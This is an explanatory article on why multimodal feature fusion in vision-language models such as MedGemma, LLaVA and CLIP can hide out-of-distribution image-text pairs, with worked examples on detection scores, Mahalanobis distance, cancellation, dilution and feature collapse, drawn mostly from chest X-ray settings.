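# Why multimodal feature fusion can hide an out-of-distribution input in a vision-language model

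## Unfamiliar image-text pairs and how they are detected

A vision-language model takes an image and a text together and produces an output from both, such as a caption, an answer to a question, or a draft medical report. The model first converts the image and the text into lists of numbers, called features. Most current models then combine the two sets of features before producing an output. This step is called multimodal feature fusion, where a modality is a kind of input, such as vision or language. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than some set of reference data, or follows a different pattern. OOD detection tries to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the model's output. Fusion makes this harder because the combined features may not preserve every difference present in the separate ones, so an image and a text that each look unusual alone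 may still look ordinary when combined.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which a radiology model confidently labelled an apple-shaped shadow in a synthetic X-ray as a prosthesis. In a hospital, a confident misreading can lead to an unnecessary chest tube or a delay in draining fluid. These are the first two consequences listed in *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark that tests for invented and omitted findings, not OOD inputs specifically.

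### From an X-ray and its report to an answer

A hospital might give a model a chest X-ray and the radiologist's report on it, and ask whether the patient needs a follow-up scan.

A computer stores the X-ray as a grid of pixel values. The model's image encoder typically cuts this grid into small square patches and maps each patch to a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The vectors then pass through layers of self-attention, where each one takes in a weighted mix of all the others. Vo (2026) writes the result as a sequence v = (v₁, …, vₘ) in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on these models. MedGemma 4B, an open medical model from Google, turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 256 such vectors, or image tokens, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025).

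The model splits the report into tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Up to this point, the model has processed the image and the text separately. The image vectors and the text vectors are the unimodal features.

*CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, sets out the next step in a form that many current systems share. A small network, the projector, converts the image features into vectors of the same length as the text vectors. The system lines up all the vectors in one row, usually with the image first, and feeds the row to a language model. In MedGemma 4B each vector in the row has 2,560 entries and passes through 34 layers. A language model of this sort processes its row from left to right, so it is the text positions, coming after the image, that draw in visual information layer by layer. By the last layer the vector at the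 end of the row depends on both the X-ray and the report. That vector is a fused feature, and the model computes its output from it: a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the row and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. In symbols,

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, u) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, u),

where v stands for the image tokens, u for the text that went in (the report and the question) and t for the tokens of the answer.

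### Where image and text meet

Not every vision-language model works this way. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on roughly 400 million image-text pairs from the web, has an image encoder and a text encoder that exchange nothing while they run. Each produces one vector, and the model compares the two by their cosine, the similarity score:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the score for images paired with their own captions and lowers it for images paired with other captions. Given the X-ray and its report, CLIP would compute a single number for how well they match, but would never form a representation that contains both. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of about 26,000 papers, therefore lists CLIP's fusion as "None (late)". *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) also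 separates dual encoders like CLIP from fusion architectures, which merge the encoders' outputs into one representation.

A second design connects the encoders through cross-attention. ViLBERT and LXMERT, two early examples, keep separate streams of vectors for the image and the text. At certain layers, each text vector is used to compute a weight for every image vector, and the weighted average of the image vectors is added to that text vector. The vector for the word "opacity" therefore includes some information about the image region where the opacity is. The remaining design, used by MedGemma and LLaVA among others, feeds projected image tokens into a language model. *CPVB-RG* (2026), another paper on chest X-ray reporting, groups the designs in much the same way, from CLIP's shared space to projected tokens.

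Some models, such as Google DeepMind's Flamingo, are hard to classify. Flamingo inserts cross-attention layers into a language model whose original weights stay frozen. *DualEdit* (2025) calls this deep fusion, as opposed to feeding image vectors in at the input. The difference matters little here, because text vectors end up containing visual information either way. Fusion in the strict sense therefore happens in cross-attention encoders and in language models with image tokens, but not in CLIP, unless someone adds a network that joins its two vectors.

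*A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a move from separate vision and language towers to designs built on a pretrained language model. Detection research has been slower to change. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed papers from leading conferences and journals up to June 2024 and found that researchers used CLIP for nearly everything and other vision-language models rarely. A result on CLIP concerns two vectors and the angle between them, so by itself it provides little evidence about what happens to a difference once many layers have mixed the modalities. It helps that the two kinds of system sometimes share parts. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a medical image encoder, MedSigLIP, that works alone for classification and retrieval and also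 supplies the image features inside MedGemma, so the same X-ray features are available before the language model processes them.

### Unfamiliar relative to what?

By the textbook definition, an input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from another. Only samples from a distribution can be observed, so in practice a dataset has to stand in for it. For chest X-rays, a common choice is MIMIC-CXR, collected at a Boston hospital. *CCS* (2026) gives its size as 377,110 images from 227,835 imaging studies, each with a written report. IU X-ray, from Indiana University, has 7,470 images and 3,955 reports. An image-report pair from IU X-ray is OOD relative to MIMIC-CXR. *CCS* trains its system only on MIMIC-CXR and uses IU X-ray as the OOD data for testing how well the system generalizes.

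The same pair is not OOD for every chest X-ray model. According to *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), the report-writing model MAIRA-2 was trained on 510,000 image-report pairs that included both collections. Calling an input "OOD" therefore means little without naming the reference data.

When a model has learned from a large part of the web, it is hard to define the distribution against which an input counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *OODBench*. Developers keep many models closed or release only the trained weights, so outsiders cannot inspect the training distribution. Even with full access, the boundary would be unclear, because a model trained on open-ended captions has no fixed list of categories. Work on CLIP has avoided this problem by changing the definition. Miyai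 and colleagues explain that an image counts as OOD in this work if it belongs to none of the classes the user names, whatever CLIP saw in pretraining. A photograph of a cat is OOD for a user who listed only breeds of dog, though CLIP has presumably seen many cats.

Lin and colleagues use another definition, counting an object as OOD when it is marginal to the scene or appears in an unusual form. This is reasonable to test, but a model's poor accuracy on their benchmark does not show that a detector would miss X-rays from a new hospital. The most defensible practice is to name the dataset the detector was fitted to and make no claim about what data the underlying model was trained on.

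### Three ways for a pair to be anomalous

With one input there is one thing to be unfamiliar. With a pair, the image may be odd, the text may be odd, or each may be fine and the combination wrong. Duong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A General-Purpose Multi-Modal OOD Detection Framework*, built three kinds of anomalous pair for testing their detector, WOOD, and their chest X-ray versions make good examples, with MIMIC-CXR as the reference:

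- A new-domain pair is an X-ray from Indiana with its own, correct report. Image and text match, but they come from elsewhere.
- A misaligned pair is a MIMIC-CXR image with a report that belongs to an image of another category.
- A corrupted pair is a MIMIC-CXR image with its correct report, after someone has whitened a few patches of the image. (Duong and colleagues call this one "noisy".)

In a misaligned pair, the image and text disagree, and a similarity score can in principle detect this. In a corrupted pair, the pixels are damaged. In a new-domain pair, the image is intact and the text describes it, so the pair differs from familiar ones only in incidental properties, such as the look of a particular scanner or the phrasing habits of a radiology department. These properties contribute little to judging whether a lung is inflamed, so a model may discard them, which makes new-domain pairs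 the central case for any question about fusion.

There is some evidence that such traces exist. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, note that image and text can each carry signals specific to a dataset. They trained linear classifiers on frozen features from OpenI (another name for the Indiana collection) and could predict which part of the dataset's organisation an example came from. Their labels came from folder names and similar metadata, not from verified hospital sites, which weakens the finding. Of the methods they tried for removing source information, the one that removed the most also did the most harm to the model's usefulness on the medical task, which suggests that source and content do not separate cleanly.

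An input's OOD status describes where it comes from and does not imply that the model will make an error. If a model correctly identifies pneumonia in images from both Indiana and Boston, it is arguably right to ignore the scanner, and an alarm about the Indiana image is a nuisance. Lin and colleagues would classify this as covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right label for a given input does not, as opposed to semantic shift, where new categories appear. But a hospital that installs a new scanner cannot know in advance that the model will read its images correctly, and if the detector does not flag them, the hospital has no reason to check.

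### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

A detector consists of a score S, which assigns a number to each image-text pair, and a threshold λ. The detector accepts the pair as ID if S ≥ λ and flags it as OOD if S < λ, following the convention in *FilterRAG* (Sarwar, 2025), a paper on visual question answering. The score may be a similarity, an inverted distance, or the model's confidence in its output. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) lists the choice of distance and the choice of threshold among the field's basic difficulties. No distance measure is neutral, since two images can be nearly identical pixel by pixel but far apart in a network's features.

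Engineers usually set the threshold from familiar data alone. Duong and colleagues, following earlier work, choose it so that 95% of ID test samples score above it. The false positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95) is the share of OOD inputs that also score above this threshold, so a lower value is better. "Positive" here means "accepted as ID".

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Say a detector gives twenty ID pairs these scores: 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.83, 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74, 0.72, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.38. To accept 95% of them, i.e. nineteen, the threshold has to be 0.61. Five OOD pairs then arrive:

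| OOD pair | Score | Accepted at 0.61? | ID pairs with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | yes | 9 |
| B | 0.68 | yes | 17 |
| C | 0.55 | no | 19 |
| D | 0.42 | no | 19 |
| E | 0.30 | no | 20 |

The detector accepts two of the five OOD inputs as ID, so the FPR95 is 40%. The last column gives the other common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random ID input gets a more normal score than a random OOD input. There are 20 × 5 = 100 ways to pick one of each, and the ID input has the more normal score in 9 + 17 + 19 + 19 + 20 = 84 of them. The AUROC is therefore 84%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

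A change in one score can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the ID pair at 0.61 had scored 0.50 instead, the threshold would have to drop to 0.50, pair C would also be accepted, and the FPR95 would rise to 60%. The AUROC would fall only from 84% to 83%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID pairs, whereas AUROC averages over all comparisons between ID and OOD pairs and can be high even when a detector accepts many OOD inputs.

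### The Mahalanobis distance

Many detectors compute their score from how far an input's features lie from those of the reference data. Ordinary straight-line distance is a poor guide, because features vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. With z for the feature vector of the input, μ for the mean of the ID features and Σ for their covariance matrix (the table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together), its square is

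D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

A detector uses −D² as its score, so a higher score means a more normal input. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) describes both this version, which uses one mean for all the reference data, and the common variant for classifiers, which uses a mean for each class and takes the distance to the nearest mean.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the centre. But D² is 2²/4 = 1 for (2, 0) and 2²/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2), because familiar inputs vary much less in the second feature.

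If one feature comes from the image and the other from the text, and they vary together with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, the formula gives D² = 0.4/0.36, about 1.1, for the point (1, 1) and D² = 3.6/0.36 = 10 for (1, −1). Each feature is one standard deviation from its mean at both points, so a detector that checked the image and text features separately would miss the unusual combination at (1, −1).

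The method works best when the ID features are roughly Gaussian, but often they aren't. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the length of the feature vectors, which varies strongly within and between classes and makes the detector worse. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the remedy as rescaling every vector to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance, and rescaling test vectors the same way.

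In the squared Mahalanobis distance D², the vector z can be the image features, the text features, the two concatenated, or the fused vector from which the model computes its answer, provided that the mean μ and covariance Σ come from the same point in the network. Two inputs with the same z get the same D², even if the original images or text were very different.

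## How combining features can erase the difference

Fusion can put two very different pairs in exactly this position. Let v be the vector for the image and, from here on, t the vector for the text that goes in. Fusion is a function F that turns the two into one fused vector,

h = F(v, t),

and nothing prevents F from giving the same h for two different pairs. If one pair is familiar and the other foreign, a detector that reads only h must accept both or flag both, whatever score it uses. An exact coincidence is rare, but the two fused vectors may also end up close together, or differ in a way that barely changes the score.

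How the model combines the vectors determines which differences disappear. Adding them can cancel a difference, concatenating them can make it hard to detect among normal features, and a small weight can shrink it. Training affects all of these designs because it determines which differences reach h.

### Cancellation

The simplest design adds the image vector v and the text vector t to get h = v + t. Suppose each vector has two features. A familiar pair has v = (2, 0) and t = (0, 2), and a foreign pair has v = (0, 2) and t = (2, 0). The two image vectors are √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, apart, and so are the two text vectors. If familiar features typically vary by 0.5, a detector that used either vector alone would flag the foreign pair. But both pairs add up to (2, 2), so a detector that uses only h cannot distinguish them.

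Concatenation places one vector after the other, which gives (2, 0, 0, 2) for the familiar pair and (0, 2, 2, 0) for the foreign one. These two vectors are 4 apart.

This example is contrived because the text shift, (2, −2), is the exact opposite of the image shift, (−2, 2), and real shifts have no particular reason to be opposite. If the image and text features each move by a distance a, and the cosine between the two movements is c, their sum moves by a√(2 + 2c). Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are roughly at right angles, so for unrelated shifts the sum moves by about 1.41a. The sum moves less than each part only when c is below −0.5.

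The same reasoning applies to every linear fusion layer. Such a layer concatenates v and t and multiplies the result by a matrix W, so h = W[v; t]. If two pairs differ by δ, their fused vectors differ by Wδ. The difference vanishes only when Wδ = 0, which means that δ lies in the null space of W. For addition, the null space contains every difference of the form (n, −n). When v, t and h have 1,000 entries each, the null space has at least 1,000 of the 2,000 dimensions, whatever the values in W. A difference in a random direction would typically lose half its squared length to the null space and keep about 71% of its length (if W scales the remaining directions equally), so it would usually remain detectable. The layer that computes the output also has a null space, which is one reason why output confidence can fail to reveal an anomaly.

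Cancellation can therefore occur in models that add image and text features, or that compress the concatenated vectors into a shorter one. It can also occur in cross-attention encoders such as ViLBERT, which also combine features by addition. Language models with image tokens are initially safer, because placing the vectors in a sequence is a form of concatenation. When the image comes first, no text information enters the image positions at any layer. But the model computes each token of its answer from only the last vector in the sequence. In MedGemma 4B, the image alone enters the language model as 256 × 2,560 = 655,360 numbers, while that last vector has 2,560. Any continuous function that maps every possible set of 655,360 numbers to 2,560 numbers must give some different sets the same result.

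Some image information may disappear even earlier, in the projector. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, give the sizes of the image features on either side of it for three open models:

| Model | Before the projector | After the projector | Total numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 589,824 → 2,359,296 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 663,552 → 262,144 |
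| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 737,280 → 516,096 |

The projectors of Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL shrink the features, so they cannot keep all possible inputs distinct, whereas LLaVA's projector could. Real images probably fill only a small part of the feature space, though, so even a shrinking projector might keep them all distinct. Li and colleagues found that many of an image's nearest neighbours change across the projector, but they point out that this change is not, strictly speaking, a loss of information.

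### Dilution

Concatenation avoids cancellation but has another problem. Suppose all features are independent and, in familiar pairs, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of the squared features. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum over d features has mean d and standard deviation √(2d).

An image from a new scanner is shifted in a way that adds 40 to the squared distance on average. With 50 image features, familiar images have a mean score of about 50 and a standard deviation of about 10, so the new image, at about 90, is 4 standard deviations above the mean. The model then appends 750 text features, all typical of familiar inputs. Familiar pairs now have a mean score of about 800 and a standard deviation of about 40, so the new pair, at about 840, is only 1 standard deviation above the mean. Adding the text features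 raises the FPR95 from about 7% to about 74% and lowers the AUROC from about 99% to about 75%.

Unlike cancellation, dilution doesn't destroy the information that the image is unusual. A detector that computed separate distances for the image and text features would still find the image 4 standard deviations out. Even with all 800 features in one vector, a detector given the direction of the shift could measure along that direction alone, where the new image lies √40, or about 6.3, standard deviations from the mean. But no one knows in advance how the next unfamiliar image will differ, so the detector uses the squared distance, which weights all directions equally and includes noise from every normal feature.

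It matters in this example that the image and text are independent. If the text features partly predict the image features, appending them can make a strange image easier to spot, just as the point (1, −1) stood out among features that normally rise and fall together. Dilution is worst when the text is normal and has little to do with what is odd about the image.

Averaging can also hide unfamiliar text. LLaVA represents an image by 576 vectors, and a short question might take up 20. A detector that averages over all these vectors gives the question a weight of about 3%, so it would have trouble detecting that the text is unfamiliar.

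### Small weights and dominant modalities

Some models control the mix with a gate, a learned number g between 0 and 1:

h = g·v + (1 − g)·t.

With g = 0.1, a shift in the image reaches h at a tenth of its original size. How easy it is to detect there depends on how much h normally varies. Suppose an image feature and a text feature are independent, each with variance 1, and the image feature shifts by 5. With equal weights, h has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 and moves by 2.5, or 3.5 standard deviations. With g = 0.1, h has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.91 and moves by 0.5, or 0.55 standard deviations, so ordinary variation in the text hides the shift.

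The small weight on the image feature and the addition together erase the difference. If the model concatenated 0.1v and 0.9t instead of adding them, the Mahalanobis distance would divide each feature by its own spread, and the image feature would again be 5 standard deviations from its mean.

Attention acts like a gate with many inputs. Its weights add up to 1, and the model recomputes them for every input. Whether vision-language models give the image a weight as low as 0.1 depends on whether attention is measured per token or summed over all image tokens. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the ratio of average attention per text token to average attention per image token. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that leaves out questions answerable from the text alone, the ratio was 2.26 in the first two layers and 33.10 in the last two. For LLaVA-1.5-7B,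 it rose from 1.91 to 15.63. Wu and colleagues call this text dominance. However, image tokens far outnumber text tokens, and in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B they still received 54.4% of the total attention on the input. A gate of 0.1 therefore describes that model as a whole poorly, but it better describes what happens to an oddity confined to a few image patches, because each patch has only a tiny weight.

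Attention weights are also weak evidence of influence. Wu and colleagues treat them as diagnostic, not as a causal measure of how much a modality matters, and one of their own results illustrates why. They sorted questions into five equal groups by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured text tokens, then removed the images. In the group with the strongest text dominance, accuracy fell from 30% to 10%. In the group with the weakest, it rose from 15% to 20%. They conclude that the model attends to images least where it needs them most. But the same numbers mean that the image had a large effect on the answers in the very group where each image token received the least attention. (The accuracies are multiples of five, so the groups may have been small.)

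Wu and colleagues' pruning experiment is more relevant to unfamiliar inputs. They removed 90% of LLaVA's image tokens, using attention to choose which to keep, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro went from 33.23% to 33.70%. Removing the same share at random lowered it to 30.29%. Most image tokens were evidently not needed to answer the questions. The researchers did not test whether the discarded tokens also held traces of where an image came from. A scanner's characteristic noise would appear in the dark corners of an X-ray as well as in the lungs, and a model can drop the corners without giving a worse answer.

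One modality can also come to dominate during training. Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues (2025), in *The More, the Merrier*, call this modality competition, where one modality suppresses the others because its signal is stronger or more reliable. Long, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection*, measured it in systems that inspect industrial products for defects, using colour images and depth maps rather than images and text.

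For each modality, Long and colleagues tracked the trace of the Fisher information matrix, computed as the average squared length of the loss gradient with respect to that modality's encoder weights. A larger value means the modality has a stronger effect on the model. When they trained three existing detectors on colour alone or depth alone, the values were similar. When they trained the same detectors on both, one modality's value became clearly larger than the other's early in training.

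They then disturbed training on purpose by blurring the inputs for a while and returning to clean data afterwards. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for telling defective products from sound ones in MVTec 3D-AD, a collection of real products in ten categories:

| Training | CFM | EasyNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data throughout | 95.4 | 92.6 |
| Colour blurred early on | 88.2 | 82.5 |
| Depth blurred early on | 86.8 | 85.4 |
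| Both blurred early on | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| Both blurred early on, then 200 extra epochs | 79.3 | 75.0 |
| Both blurred later | 94.1 | 91.8 |
| Clean data, with the proposed correction | 96.1 | 93.8 |

The early phase clearly matters, and 200 extra passes through the clean data repaired almost none of the damage. It is less clear that suppression caused it. Performance fell most when both inputs were blurred and neither had an advantage, so the results may reflect poor data early in training more than competition between modalities. The correction, which slows learning in the leading modality and strengthens the link between the two, added only 0.7 and 1.2 points. Long and colleagues' results concern how much a model learns from each input. They did not follow individual defects through the fusion step, so the results don't show whether fusion hides a defect that was visible in one input alone.

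### Feature collapse

Training largely determines whether a difference falls into a null space or receives a small weight. If every training image comes from the same hospital, the training loss is the same whether or not the features encode how its scanner's images look.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, reduce the problem to two features. Both x₁ and x₂ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors. The best classifier looks at x₁ and ignores x₂. It therefore treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), although 1000 is absurdly far from anything in the training data. Their paper introduced the name "feature collapse" for what can follow in a deep network, which maps OOD inputs to the same features as ID inputs.

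Whether the classifier is wrong to ignore x₂ depends on what x₂ measures. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about a value of 1000, but if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet, ignoring it is correct. The training data do not determine which case applies, and forcing a network to stay sensitive to everything can make classification harder.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), measured the effect. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the models' uncertainty could distinguish these from photographs of house numbers. They tried two methods that place a Gaussian process on top of the network's features. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that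 becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data, so it relies on the features to keep unfamiliar inputs far from that data. With an ordinary network, one method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, even though its classification accuracy was 93.6%. With a network constrained to approximately preserve distances, the AUROC was 0.959 and the accuracy 95.7%.

The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap. The other method reached 0.876 even without the constraint, which means an ordinary network does not always lose the difference. Still, the first method's accuracy did not reveal that its uncertainty score was useless.

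The constraint requires the distance between two feature vectors to lie within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖, with L₁ > 0.

The left-hand side prevents collapse, where two different inputs have the same features. The right-hand side keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which helps the model generalize.

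According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), collapse makes OOD detection from high-level features impossible. This is true for OOD inputs whose features coincide with those of ID inputs, but they may be only some of the OOD inputs in a dataset. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) checks for collapse by estimating how densely the ID features fill the region around each input's features, then comparing the densities for ID and OOD inputs. If the two ranges do not overlap, no OOD input has collapsed onto an ID one. Overlap does not prove collapse, because different points can have the same density.

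Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, go further and claim that collapse is inevitable when all training data come from one domain, such as a single type of medical image. They divide the input x into features x_y that determine the class and independent features x_d that identify the domain, and assume that training finds a representation z which keeps everything needed for the label y while minimizing

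L = I(x; z) − β·I(z; y).

I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another. If z stores information about the domain, the first term rises because z then contains more information about x. The second term stays the same because every training example has the same domain, so knowing the domain doesn't help predict y. The best z therefore contains no information about the domain, which means I(x_d; z) = 0.

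The proof concerns an ideal that real training only approximates, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice. Their measurements suggest that it did not. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on microscope images of colon tissue and tested it on eight unrelated datasets. With the largest softmax probability as the score, FPR95 averaged 53.0% across these datasets and was 38.2% for handwritten digits, which look nothing like tissue. Scoring the same network's features by Mahalanobis distance lowered the average to 12.5%, which would have been impossible if the features had held no information about the domain.

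The comparison with DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, is stronger evidence that training on one domain makes images from other domains harder to detect. On average across ten single-domain datasets, a nearest-neighbour detector accepted 0.9% of images from other domains when it used the original DINOv2 features, and 25.4% after Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on each dataset's labels. But the original features were worse for recognizing new classes within the same domain, with an FPR95 of 79.7% compared with 61.9% after fine-tuning.

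All of these experiments used image classifiers. Web training data for a vision-language model covers many domains, and captions often mention the kind of image ("an X-ray", "a sketch"), so training rewards keeping some information about the source. The argument applies more directly to a model that a hospital has fine-tuned on its own images and reports. Even there, it implies only that training does not reward keeping traces of the source, and we cannot infer from it how quickly those traces fade.

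### What no detector can recover

Feature collapse, cancellation and small weights can all bring the familiar and unfamiliar distributions of h closer together. The total variation distance measures how far apart they remain. Let P be the distribution of h for ID pairs and Q the distribution for OOD pairs. Then

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where the maximum runs over all sets A of possible values of h. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

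A detector that reads only h accepts the pairs whose h falls in some set A. It accepts a share P(A) of ID pairs and a share Q(A) of OOD pairs, and by definition these shares cannot differ by more than TV(P, Q). If TV(P, Q) is 0.1 and the detector accepts 95% of ID pairs, it must accept at least 85% of OOD pairs. In general, the FPR95 is at least 0.95 − TV(P, Q). The AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 59.5% when TV(P, Q) is 0.1. These limits apply to any detector that reads only h, regardless of its training or scoring method.

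The data-processing inequality connects this limit to fusion. It states that applying a function to the inputs cannot increase the total variation distance between the input distributions. If a detector accepts the fused vectors h in a set A, a detector with access to v and t can make the same decisions by accepting exactly the pairs (v, t) that F maps into A. The inequality also has a version for mutual information, I(S; h) ≤ I(S; v, t), where S is the source of the pair.

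Applied to the invented examples, the distance separates lost information from information that a particular score fails to use:

| Example | TV before fusion | TV after fusion | Lowest FPR95 the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation by addition | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Image weight of 0.1, then addition | 0.99 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 750 normal text features appended | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0% |

For the small weight, the best possible detector accepts about 86% of OOD inputs, because the limit is not always attainable. In the dilution example, the distance does not change. The FPR95 of 74% in that example came from using the squared distance as the score, and a better score could give a lower FPR95.

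With real features, nobody knows the total variation distance exactly, but a detector's success sets a minimum for it. A detector's failure does not prove that the distance is small. In the colon experiment by Yang and colleagues, the largest softmax probability had an FPR95 of only 3.3% on chest X-rays, so the total variation distance between the network's outputs for the two kinds of image was at least 0.95 − 0.033 = 0.917. The features were at least that far apart too, because the network computes its outputs from them. ReAct, another score computed from the same network, accepted 41.0% of the X-rays. On these numbers, that failure was due to the score, although Yang and colleagues cite it as an example of domain feature collapse.

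If F is invertible, meaning that v and t can be recovered from h, the distance stays the same, so fusion need not hide the difference. Concatenation is invertible, and so are networks built entirely from reversible layers, although van Amersfoort and colleagues note that these networks need considerably more memory and can be difficult to train. Even with an invertible F, the difference can be hard to detect, as dilution shows, and a difference that survives only in the eighth decimal place is lost when the computer rounds.

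Fusion can even reveal relations that pairwise comparisons miss. Koutoupis and colleagues tested a relation among three variables in which the first two together determine the third, but no single variable gives information about another. A model trained to compare the variables two at a time stayed at chance, about 3%, when identifying one variable from the other two. A model that first fused two variables and then compared the result with the remaining one became more accurate as the relation grew stronger.

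*Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested fusion and detection together on a simulated robot that had to insert a peg into a hole. The system fused camera images, depth images, force readings and the arm's own position into one vector. It learned to keep this vector nearly the same when one input was missing, which could hide a broken sensor, but it also learned to reconstruct each input from the vector. When a reconstruction differed too much from the actual reading, the system discarded that sensor. With corrupted depth images, the robot succeeded in 82.0% of trials when the system discarded the sensor and in 0.7% when it did not, compared with 96.7% when all sensors worked. With corrupted force readings, discarding the sensor did not help (78.0% with discarding and 81.3% without). The detector compares each reconstruction with the original reading, so the limit on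 detectors that use only h does not apply to it.

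## Why a matching image and caption from another source can look normal

Although CLIP never merges its image and text vectors by addition or weighting, a detector that uses only their similarity score has less information than one that uses a fused vector, because the score reduces both vectors to a single number. The score measures how well the image and text match, and a pair can match perfectly even if it comes from a hospital or website that the reference data do not include.

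### The same cosine in an unfamiliar place

Let a and b be the vectors of an X-ray and its report, and let R be a rotation, which changes the direction of vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. In matrix terms, RᵀR is the identity, so

cos(Ra, Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb / (‖Ra‖ ‖Rb‖) = aᵀb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = cos(a, b).

Rotating the image and caption vectors together doesn't change their similarity score. In two dimensions, take an image vector a = (1, 0) and a caption vector b = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the cosine is still 0.8. If familiar image vectors all lie near (1, 0), a detector that used only the image vector would flag the second pair.

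Changes other than rotations can also keep the cosine fixed. The version of CLIP used in most detection research produces vectors with 512 entries. Once scaled to length 1, an image vector and a text vector can together vary in 1,022 independent directions, and fixing their cosine removes only one. The limits on detectors that use only a fused vector h therefore apply equally to a detector that uses only the similarity score s.

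This argument shows only that a foreign pair can have a normal score, and there is no reason to think that moving from Boston to Indiana rotates CLIP's vectors. CLIP's training is a better reason to expect normal scores from real foreign pairs. Training raised the cosine of every matching pair, whichever website it came from, so a well-trained CLIP should give matching pairs a high score regardless of source.

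CLIP may give a matching pair a low score if pairs of that kind were rare in its training data. But such a score depends on CLIP's training data, not on the detector's reference data. If CLIP handles X-rays badly, it will handle the Boston ones badly too.

### Comparing an image with class names

Much of the research on CLIP and OOD detection uses similarity in another way, which is easy to confuse with the comparison of an image and its own caption. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). The user lists K class names, and CLIP encodes a sentence such as "this is a photo of a sparrow" for each. With sᵢ for the cosine between the image and the sentence for class i, the score is

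S_MCM = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ is a temperature, which Ming and colleagues set to 1 in most experiments. An image with a high score fits one class clearly better than the rest, and the detector accepts it. No caption enters the formula. If somebody swaps the caption of a photograph for a wrong one, the similarity score of the pair changes, but its MCM score stays exactly the same.

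Dividing by the sum matters because CLIP's cosines lie close together. Suppose there are three classes, and a familiar image has cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 with them, while a foreign image has 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29. The largest cosine is the same for both images, but with τ = 1 the MCM score is 0.356 for the familiar image and 0.336 for the foreign one, because the score depends only on the differences between the cosines. On ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, dividing by the sum lowered the average FPR95 from 69.08% to 42.74%.

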